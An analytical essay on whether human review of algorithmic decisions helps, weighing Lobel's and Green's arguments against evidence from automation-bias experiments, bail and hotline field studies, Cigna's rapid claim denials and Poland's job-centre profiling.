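A safeguard is unrealistic if nobody can carry it out. If a bank received twenty thousand applications a week and spent ten minutes reviewing each, it would need about ninety full-time officers, which would be expensive but possible for a large bank. At two minutes each, it would need about eighteen, but they might not notice much in that time. Judging whether human review is realistic requires knowing the caseload, the time available, and how well people can follow what the system does. For data minimisation, it requires knowing whether a developer can tell in advance which data a system will need.

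A safeguard is normatively flawed if it is wrong even when people carry it out properly. Suppose the bank hires the ninety officers, trains them well and gives them all the time they want. If they still reject a larger number of reliable borrowers than the model would have, their review harms applicants. Establishing this requires comparing results with and without careful review. A study in which hurried reviewers miss errors would not be enough, because they may have missed them only for lack of time.

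These criticisms also call for different remedies. More staff, or using the algorithm for fewer decisions, could make an unrealistic safeguard workable, but neither would fix a safeguard that makes decisions worse.

Lobel's case against the defaults is about outcomes, but she recognises that some people want a human decision for its own sake, or regard surveillance as wrong whatever its consequences. She neither denies nor defends such reasons. She asks those who hold them to say so openly, and to say how much inaccuracy or unfairness they would accept in return.

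### Critics who want opposite things

Green agrees with Lobel that human oversight tends to fail. He reads the vast majority of studies as suggesting that people cannot reliably carry out the oversight that policies require. He adds that these policies make matters worse by giving agencies and the public a false sense of security about faulty systems and by shifting blame onto junior staff. In Detroit, for example, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The companies behind the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

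Lobel similarly warns that requiring a human decision may legitimise flawed algorithms and remove the pressure to improve them. But she wants more automation, while Green wants governments to justify an algorithm and win public approval before they may use it.

Lobel and Green disagree less than they seem to, because they are considering different systems. Lobel starts with a system that has proved better than people, and asks why anyone should be allowed to make its decisions worse. Green is concerned with systems so doubtful that officials will accept them only with human oversight, and replies that officials should improve them or stop using them. Both could be right about their own case. They disagree about systems that nobody has properly compared with anything. Lobel argues that leaving such a system unused may already be causing avoidable deaths or unfairness, while Green puts the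 burden of proof on the agency that wants to use it. He also holds that some government decisions should respond to individual circumstances, which a fixed rule handles badly even when its forecasts are accurate.

Coglianese and Hefter (2022), in *From Negative to Positive Algorithm Rights*, side with Lobel, and Coglianese has since joined her in arguing that government agencies should automate where that serves public goals better. The 2022 article traces the history of DNA analysis, breathalysers and radar speed detectors, all of which met resistance before the law came to require their use. Coglianese and Hefter argue that the law may come to require algorithms too, as people recognise how often human officials err. But they expect this to happen only as the tools mature, with qualified staff, audits and meaningful oversight, so people would still have plenty of work to do. The comparison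 is also somewhat too favourable to scoring models, because a second instrument can check a speed reading on the spot, whereas a forecast of default takes years to check.

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl concludes that the right has failed on all counts. Instead, he wants the law to protect human agency by involving people before, after and above the loop.

By itself, a finding that human reviewers perform badly is equally good evidence for automation, for using fewer algorithms, or for moving people to a different part of the process.

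### Does human error cause 94 per cent of crashes?

Lobel asks policymakers to compare humans and machines on the evidence, so her own evidence should be examined too. *Automation Rights* cites the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, for the claim that 94 per cent of serious crashes are due to human error. From this, she infers that self-driving vehicles could dramatically reduce accidents.

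The essay links to NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), which does not support the claim. Investigators studied a sample of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007 and looked for the "critical reason" for each, meaning the last failure in the chain of events leading to the crash. They assigned that reason to the driver in an estimated 94 per cent of cases. But the report states that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", nor as a finding of fault.

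The method also made a high figure likely. Investigators normally recorded one critical reason per crash, so if a driver took a badly designed bend too fast, the crash would count as driver error and the bend would not be counted. They examined vehicles only from the outside, and could easily have missed faults in the engine or steering.

Lobel repeated a common mistake that the regulator had helped spread. Vice's *Famous Statistic Blaming Car Crashes on Human Error Is Wrong* traced the number to the 2015 report and pointed out the same warning. In *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), published almost three years before Lobel's essay, Streetsblog interviewed Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, about why she had wanted NHTSA to remove the claim from its materials.

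After an aircraft and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, Homendy (2026) said in *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision* that human error in complex systems "isn't a cause; it's a consequence". She recalled a train that hit a truck on a level crossing in Missouri in 2022. Her agency did not blame the truck driver, because the crossing gave drivers a poor view of approaching trains, and its findings helped the state deal with 49 other crossings as well. Comparing human drivers with automated ones would leave out a third option, rebuilding the crossing. Green argues that blaming an algorithm's operator hides the role of the people who chose the system, much as blaming drivers for crashes hides the role of carmakers and traffic engineers.

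Part of Lobel's argument holds. Of the crashes in which investigators assigned the critical reason to the driver, about 41 per cent involved failures of recognition, such as distraction, and 7 per cent involved sleep or similar lapses. A computer does not fall asleep, but it can fail in ways of its own, which a survey of ordinary cars from 2005 to 2007 could not record. The 94 per cent figure therefore cannot establish that automated driving is safer. Lobel may well be right that it is, but showing this would require crash rates for automated and human-driven vehicles on comparable roads.

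Lobel's aviation example also needs correcting. International rules allow aircraft to fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on, and she calls this a rule that takes humans out of the loop. But the pilots still watch the instruments from the cockpit and can take over, so they are on the loop. The rule helps her argument by showing that regulators will sometimes forbid routine manual control, but it keeps the human supervisor.

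### Do risk scores reduce racial bias?

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Lobel acknowledges the dispute over its biases but writes that the empirical evidence "demonstrates" that shifting to such tools reduces overall racial bias and the harms of arbitrary policing.

The part about policing fits poorly, since a court sees the score only after the police have made an arrest. The part about bias depends on the measure used, which could be the number of Black defendants held in jail, the share of harmless defendants whom the tool labels dangerous, or whether the same score means the same risk for Black and white defendants. A tool can improve on one measure and do worse on another.

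Some evidence does favour Lobel. Green, who is critical of these tools, grants that algorithms have made some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. But he also lists criminal justice among the fields where the systems in use have had high error rates, and cites research that found them biased. It is uncertain whether COMPAS is even more accurate than people. In an experiment that Lobel mentions, people predicted reoffending about as well as the tool did, though she objects that the researchers gave them an artificial advantage by telling them along the way how they were doing.

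A larger difficulty is that judges, not COMPAS, decide sentences. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score if they used their own discretion, and required a list of warnings to accompany it. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since a score that is not allowed to change any sentence has no use. He also cites several studies in which judges often overrode risk scores in punitive and racially biased ways. A score that would reduce bias if courts always followed it may therefore not reduce it when judges choose whether to follow it.

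"Demonstrates" is too strong for such a record. The same studies do lend some support to Lobel's third premise, because they suggest that the person who makes the final decision can reintroduce bias. To confirm it, researchers would have to show that following the scores alone would have been fairer to defendants.

Lobel also cites Amit Haim's study of algorithms that help caseworkers investigate suspected child abuse. The tools improved the caseworkers' abilities and lowered the risk of invasive investigations. People and algorithms worked together, so this success is evidence for a well-designed human role rather than for removing the caseworker.

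## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Human reviewers catch some of a machine's errors, but they also reverse outputs that were right. Review helps if they correct more errors than they introduce, which depends partly on how often the machine is wrong. In experiments where the machine was more accurate than people, adding a person made the results worse on average than using the machine alone. Reviewers have done better when they had information the machine lacked, or could quickly check its output against the evidence.

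### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose the bank's model makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and an officer reviews them all. The model is wrong at a rate e. The officer reverses a share h of the wrong decisions, which corrects them, and a share f of the right ones, which spoils them. The error rate after her review is:

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the machine gets a share e of decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrects a share h of those errors but wrongly overturns a share f of the correct decisions. The error rate after review is e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f, where the first term is the errors she misses and the second is the errors she adds. Review reduces errors only if e·h is greater than (1 − e)·f, that is, if she corrects more decisions than she makes wrong.

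Now take an officer who reverses half of the wrong decisions and only 2 per cent of the right ones.

| | Model wrong 10% of the time | Model wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors she corrects | 500 | 50 |
| Right decisions she spoils | 180 | 198 |
| Errors after review | 680 | 248 |

This officer is 25 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one, so she is not guessing. She removes about a third of the worse model's errors but more than doubles the better model's. Her break-even point is a model error rate of f/(h + f), or about 3.8 per cent. Below that, the bank makes fewer mistakes without her, because there are so few errors to find and so many right decisions to wrongly reverse. A review that was useful when the bank installed the model can therefore become harmful after an upgrade, even if the officer works just as well as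 before.

An officer who reversed decisions at random would reverse equal shares of the model's wrong and correct decisions (h = f), so she would reduce errors only if the model was wrong more than half the time.

These sums treat all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. Suppose all 10,000 decisions are refusals. The officer can err by missing a wrong refusal, which leaves a reliable borrower without a loan, or by reversing a correct one, which gives a loan to someone who will default. With the better model, her review gets loans for 50 reliable borrowers but also produces 198 bad loans, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong refusal does about four times as much harm as a bad loan. With the worse model, it gets loans for 500 reliable borrowers and produces 180 bad loans, so it is worthwhile unless a bad loan does nearly three times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

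The bank and the applicant will probably disagree about how much each kind of error matters. A bad loan can cost the bank the whole sum, while turning away a good borrower costs it only the interest. The borrower, however, may lose a flat. A legislator who cares most about wrongful refusals could reasonably require human review even if it increases the total number of errors.

The starting error rate also matters where the law requires review only on request. Refusals that people contest are probably wrong more often than the rest. If the model is wrong in 1 per cent of all refusals but 10 per cent of contested ones, the officer in the table would increase the number of errors by reviewing every refusal, but reduce it by reviewing only the contested ones.

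Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a more general version of this condition. They assume that the machine is more accurate than the person, and that any answer the two agree on stands. The pair then does better than either alone if and only if the machine was wrong in more than half of the cases where the person's answer prevailed over it. About 74 per cent of the officer's reversals are right with the worse model, and only 20 per cent with the better one. To find out whether its reviewers help, a bank could therefore start by checking a sample of their overrides.

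### Accepting the machine's mistakes

Automation bias lowers h, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer reverses. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions they saw came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them in advance. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

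| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The left-hand column also shows that radiologists departed from nearly a fifth of the right suggestions. With these figures in the formula, the very experienced readers would improve on a system only if it was wrong more than about 28 per cent of the time, and the inexperienced ones only if it was wrong more than half the time. The suggestions in the experiment were wrong 30 per cent of the time, so the most experienced group was about as accurate as the suggestions.

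In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) warns against applying these numbers to hospitals. Systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than the one in the experiment, and no patient's treatment depended on the experiment's readings. The ten correct suggestions at the start also made the system seem credible. The experiment therefore shows that experts can fall for wrong advice, but not how often they do so at work.

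Experience seems to help. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63 per cent unremarkable when working alone, but only 23 per cent when they saw the markings. Very experienced readers called 63 per cent unremarkable both times. Thirty readings per group and condition are too few to show that specialists are immune, and the most experienced mammogram readers were misled by more than half of the wrong suggestions.

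A machine can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the AI. A loan officer who looks closely only at the applications a model has marked could make the same kind of mistake.

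People may defer in this way to any confident adviser. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses about as much whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert. Training may not be enough to prevent this deference. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course diagnosed six written cases with help from a language model. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. But the result is a reason for caution about Article 14 of the AI Act, which relies partly on overseers remaining aware of automation bias.

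### Overruling the machine selectively

Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. Selective override is the habit of following a machine when it confirms one's preference and overruling it when it doesn't. This raises f, the share of correct outputs that a reviewer reverses, and the added errors can fall mostly on one group of applicants.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest experiment on this with people who make such decisions for a living. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict how applicants would perform. A "generic" model used gender and nationality and favoured men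 and Germans, while a "fair" model left both out.

Next, 1,411 bank and human resources professionals each chose between two applicants twelve times. Some had advice from one of the models and knew which kind it was, while the others worked alone. They could earn more by picking applicants who performed well. The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55 per cent of the time, and they followed the fair model no more often than the generic one.

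| Average result of the professionals' choices | No AI | With generic AI | If they had always followed generic AI | With fair AI | If they had always followed fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid on a loan of 100 | 109 | 110 | 120 | 107 | 115 |
| Sums completed by the person hired | 59 | 60 | 65 | 60 | 61 |

The professionals' unaided choices were no better than picking at random, and the advice did not improve them. This is limited evidence for automation, because the experiment put the professionals at a disadvantage. They saw only the six attributes that the generic model also used, so they had no information of their own to contribute. The researchers also did not test the models on a separate set of applicants, which may make the models look better than they were.

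Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women and Germans. With the generic model, they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans. So the reviewers did not correct the machine's bias, and changing the model did more for equal treatment of men and women than human review did.

The same experiment partly supports Lobel's claim that a human can add bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the experiment, reports that professionals' own preferences influenced their choices equally with and without a model, so the AI neither reduced nor strengthened their usual biases. In follow-up interviews, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override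 the model.

### Better than people, or better than the machine?

Much of the disagreement about human review comes from comparing it with different things. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large gain, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations. The first figure is useful to a bank deciding whether to give its officers a model, while the second is more relevant if the bank already has a good model and is deciding whether to keep an officer.

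The average also combines opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

They illustrate this with an experiment in which people used an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on each of two tasks. In identifying fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. The AI's error rate was the same in both tasks, so the difference must come from h and f.

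All these experiments predate current AI models. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising advanced AI, points out that the overall loss disappears if only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted. Newer results are mixed. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 did little better than those without it, with median scores of 76 and 74 per cent, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92.

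A study of debt cases in Los Angeles had better results. When a defendant doesn't respond to a claim, the court can grant the creditor a default judgment after checking that the papers are in order. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built a language-model assistant that checks seven legal requirements. They then gave 66 law students up to ten minutes to review each case. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than students without it, and about a quarter faster. Students using the assistant also did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant.

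| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Diagnosing written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% | Sánchez |
| Checking the last payment date and time limit of a debt claim | 78% | 87% | 88% | Worledge and colleagues |

Campagner and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied their condition to seven clinical studies. Clinicians working with the AI outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in only three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the clinicians' overrides did not meet the condition. They call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing or able to correct it. That may happen, but it isn't needed to explain a failure of this kind.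 Even if clinicians stay just as alert, they will find fewer errors to correct when the AI makes fewer.

Defenders of human review often cite breast screening, where there is strong evidence that giving radiologists an AI helps. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual reading by two radiologists. It cut the reading workload by 44 per cent, and cancers surfaced between screenings no more often. But the trial can't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught, because no group of women had their images read by the AI alone.

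### What a laboratory task leaves out

Experiments need plenty of machine errors so that researchers can observe overrides without a long wait. The physicians with AI-literacy training got bad advice in half of their cases. Someone who meets an error that often has good reason to be alert, but an officer who meets one in a hundred cases may stop looking. A value of h measured in an experiment may therefore not hold at the error rate of a working system, and the net benefit of review certainly can't be carried over.

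Other features of experiments put reviewers at a disadvantage. Reviewers usually see only what the machine sees, as the professionals in the European study did, while a real loan officer can ask for a missing payslip. They also get little feedback, and several of the European professionals complained that they could not tell whether their choices, or the AI's, had been right.

A study that lasts an afternoon also can't measure how years of working with a machine affect a reviewer's skill. Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced an AI aid, their detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The researchers compared only the three months before with the three months after, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop. If the effect is real, relying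 on the machine gradually weakens the skill reviewers need to check it.

Reviewers in laboratory studies also face few consequences for being wrong, whereas a judge who releases someone against a computer's advice may be criticised in the press.

### Judges and hotline screeners

Bail decisions provide some of the best field evidence. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary by the American economic research organisation NBER, describes decisions in one American city from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant would misbehave before trial, along with a recommendation on release, and were free to ignore both.

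As with the bank's refused applicants, nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released, so researchers can't directly count the judges' mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed statistical methods to get round this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. In the formula, h was about the same as f for most of them, so their overrides would add errors to any reasonably accurate tool.

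According to *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. Letting every judge override the algorithm therefore keeps these judges' corrections along with the other judges' mistakes, and a ban on overrides would remove both. The results also depend on the algorithm, since the same judges would look better against a worse one. Bail decisions involve more than predicting misconduct, because a judge may think that some risks do not justify jail.

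Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for the judge, who can point to the recommendation if the defendant commits a crime. If so, some of what looks like automation bias is self-protection. A judge may follow the algorithm despite serious doubts about it, and training her to notice its errors would then do little good.

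Judges also differed in how closely they followed the recommendations. Albright found that, as a result, lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. This could happen even if no judge treated the two groups differently, for instance if the judges who followed the tool least happened to see more Black defendants.

The most encouraging field study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, examined a child maltreatment hotline where staff use an algorithm's risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Because of a technical glitch, the tool showed them the wrong score for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault.

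Chouldechova and her co-authors (2022), reporting on the same hotline, found that these screeners' decisions moved closer to the algorithm's assessments after the tool arrived. So the staff used the tool and still resisted some of its errors, which is what policies on human oversight are meant to achieve. This counts against Green's view that people can't reliably perform this role, at least as a universal claim.

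However, the study compared the faulty scores with the scores the tool should have shown, not with what later happened to each child, so it doesn't show that children were safer. A glitch may also be easier to notice than a model that is poor throughout. Sánchez gives the example of a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had tested it independently. A later evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. This was hard for doctors to discover because they see alerts one patient at a time, and a person over the loop, who reviews results in aggregate, would have had a better chance.

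### What successful reviewers had to go on

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case of a useful override. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. According to Campagner and colleagues, reviewers help if they find real exceptions like this more often than they invent false ones.

Hotline screeners are well placed to find the machine's errors, because they know what the caller alleged and can compare that with the score. The professionals in the European experiment had no comparable source of information. This difference probably explains much of why the screeners corrected the machine and the professionals didn't, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. It is also unclear what the best bail judges knew that their colleagues didn't.

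Reviewers can catch errors without separate information if they can check the output easily. The law students in Los Angeles worked from the same court files as the AI, about 55 pages per case, but each recommendation came with a quotation or table that they could check against the page in the file. They caught most of the AI's errors, though they accepted a few on points that unaided students got right. The gains were largest for requirements that meant searching many pages for a date, an address or an amount.

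Evidence that a reviewer can check is different from an ordinary explanation of the AI's reasoning. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Worledge and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people accept more wrong advice. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can look again at a marked spot in seconds, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Credit scores are partly checkable. An officer can confirm from documents that the applicant missed two payments, but not whether the risk of default is 7 per cent or 4 per cent.

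Another way to keep a reviewer's judgement independent is to ask for it before she sees the machine's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. They simulated it with over 41,000 recorded decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and predictions of rearrest. In all ten, the procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. It also took more human work, because a second person had to decide 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

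Oddly, the procedure did this while catching fewer of the machine's errors.

| When person and AI disagreed | Person who received the AI's advice | Second person who broke the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who had already made up their minds mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. This protected them from bad advice, but it also led them to reject a lot of good advice. Because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases, accepting its advice more often gave better results overall. This finding seems to contradict the mammography experiment, where radiologists followed most of the wrong suggestions. One likely reason for the difference is that those radiologists saw the suggestion while they were still forming a view.

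A legislator would have to decide what human review is for. The independent procedure is better for reducing errors overall, but people who stick to their first judgement may serve the applicant better if the aim is to stop the machine's own mistakes, perhaps because a wrongful refusal is much worse than a bad loan. Neither arrangement works well with reviewers who are bad at the task. In the dataset on deceptive hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51 per cent of the time, the independent procedure did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations.

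At the bank, then, an officer who only rereads the application the model has scored will probably add little. She is more likely to find a real error if she can call the applicant and learn that the two missed payments were a former employer's payroll mistake. But an officer with hundreds of files to clear in a day will not have time for many such calls.

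## Can people review decisions at the volume and complexity of current systems?

An organisation can review thousands of decisions a day if it hires enough people. Some large organisations have instead kept reviewers in place but stopped doing most of the review. The output of general-purpose AI models, which can take on many tasks that nobody specified in advance, is harder to review because a reviewer may have to redo a piece of analysis to find out whether it is right. Reviewing decisions one by one remains practical where a mistake is serious enough to justify several minutes of someone's time, and where checking the evidence is quicker than doing the whole task.

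### How many reviewers would it take?

The number of reviewers needed equals the number of decisions made each day multiplied by the time it takes to review each one, divided by the length of a working day. Suppose the bank now makes 10,000 loan decisions a day and each reviewer works 7.5 hours.

| Time per decision | Total work per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1,667 hours | About 222 |
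| 2 minutes | 333 hours | About 44 |
| 30 seconds | 83 hours | About 11 |
| 1.2 seconds | 3.3 hours | One, for less than half a day |

An officer who has ten minutes for an application can read it, compare it with the payslips and occasionally make a phone call, but with two minutes she can do little more than read it.

The cost of review per decision doesn't rise with volume, so a staff of 222 is less prohibitive than it sounds. If a reviewer costs the bank 60,000 euros a year and works 1,650 hours, a ten-minute review costs about 6 euros, which is negligible on a loan of 10,000 euros. The Austrian phone company that refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month would spend more than half of the first month's payment on the same review. Whether human review is unrealistic, as Lobel calls it, therefore depends less on the number of decisions than on how much each is worth.

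### 300,000 refusals at 1.2 seconds each

The last row of the table comes from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Internal documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined show that Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes each, the refusals would have kept about 167 doctors busy full time for the two months.

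Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The insurer Cigna had a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. A program flagged claims that didn't match the list, and doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty refusals took about ten seconds. Another doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared these cases.

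Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that its reviews took place after treatment, so no patient went without care. Patients were still billed for their tests, however. The company's explanation also fits poorly with one of its own presentations. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. It estimated that adding the test to the list would let it deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

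That saving comes to about 135 dollars per refused claim. According to former executives, refusing a claim after the usual review by a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna would therefore have lost money by reviewing these claims properly instead of paying them. The duty to involve a doctor had protected patients even when no doctor looked at their claims, because it made small refusals unprofitable. That protection ended once a doctor's signature cost almost nothing.

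Patients could still appeal, but Cigna expected only about 5 per cent to do so. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused his claim for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

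Cigna also runs private plans under the public Medicare programme, where patients appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance. They won about 80 per cent of those appeals, according to figures from a congressional committee chair that ProPublica reported. This suggests that an insurer can't assume a refusal was right because the patient didn't appeal. The figures don't show that 80 per cent of all refusals were wrong, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

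### Polish clerks and the one-in-a-hundred override

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the program calculated a score from 24 items of data, some from registration and the rest from an interview. About two-thirds of people were in the second group, which got the most help. Around 30 per cent were in the third, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and the job centres offered them little in practice.

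Officially, the program only gave advice, and a clerk could reject its result. According to early statistics, clerks did so in just under one case in 100. The main reason was a lack of time to consider decisions in detail, but clerks also feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

A low override rate could mean that reviewers are careless or that the program is nearly always right. There are reasons to doubt that this program was. In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third group. But the override rate may understate the clerks' influence. When someone described their main obstacle to finding work, the clerk had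 to match the answer to one of 22 options, and that choice could affect the score. The computer effectively decided in many areas, while in others it was one part of a wider assessment.

Unlike Cigna's doctors, the Polish clerks dealt with the people concerned and could learn facts the program didn't have. The hotline screeners who resisted faulty risk scores had a similar advantage. Giving the Polish clerks more time might not have changed much by itself, because they were less likely to be blamed for accepting the program's result than for departing from it.

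The people being profiled could do even less, since they had no right to learn how the program scored them, to challenge the result or to ask for human intervention. The labour ministry disclosed the interview questions and scoring rules only after disputes with the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, one of which ended in court. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that the software let the government replace groups defined in law with individual assessments hidden in an algorithm. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

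Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, distinguish between having a human in the loop and appearing to have one. When human involvement is only apparent, they argue, people lose a meaningful opportunity to contest decisions, and the public finds it harder to debate whether it wants those decisions automated. Van Terheyden's refusal letter carried a doctor's signature, so most patients would assume a doctor had considered the case.

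Wilson and colleagues call this kind of reassurance "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, and suggest asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. Cigna's time records and Poland's override statistics are useful evidence here. A regulator could ask for both types of record from any organisation that claims to review its decisions.

### When checking means doing the work again

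A doctor with the patient's file could probably have checked one of Cigna's refusals in a few minutes, because the program had made a simple comparison. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a paper on British policing, focuses on systems whose work is much harder to check.

Relins and Birks start with narrow tools, which developers build for one task. Such a tool produces a score or a match, and its developers can measure how often it is wrong. The officer uses what she knows about the case to decide whether the result makes sense, and doesn't need to retrace the calculation.

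General-purpose AI can summarise a witness statement or write an assessment of the risk someone faces, which is analytical work that a police officer would otherwise do. To spot an error, the officer must either already know the correct analysis, in which case the output adds nothing new, or work it out, which takes the time the system was supposed to save. Relins and Birks conclude that human review of such work is "conceptually incoherent", because a police force can't fully automate the analysis and also have the full benefit of an officer's judgement.

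An analysis can mislead even if every statement in it is true. For instance, a summary might leave out an earlier emergency call from the same address. Asking the model for its reasons may not help, since models can produce fluent justifications that have little to do with what determined the answer.

Reserving careful review for important cases is also hard. An incident summary, for example, may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether someone needs protection.

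The argument works well for an open-ended assessment of a long file, but "incoherent" is too strong in general. If an analysis takes an hour to write and 40 minutes to check, the force still saves 20 minutes. Some answers are also much easier to check than to find, such as the dates and amounts that the Los Angeles law students checked against their AI assistant's quotations.

Relins and Birks would class that assistant as general-purpose AI, since they want rules to depend on the underlying model, not the product built on it. But the students could check its work because each legal requirement had a fairly definite answer somewhere in the file. How easily someone can review an output therefore depends at least as much on the task as on the type of model.

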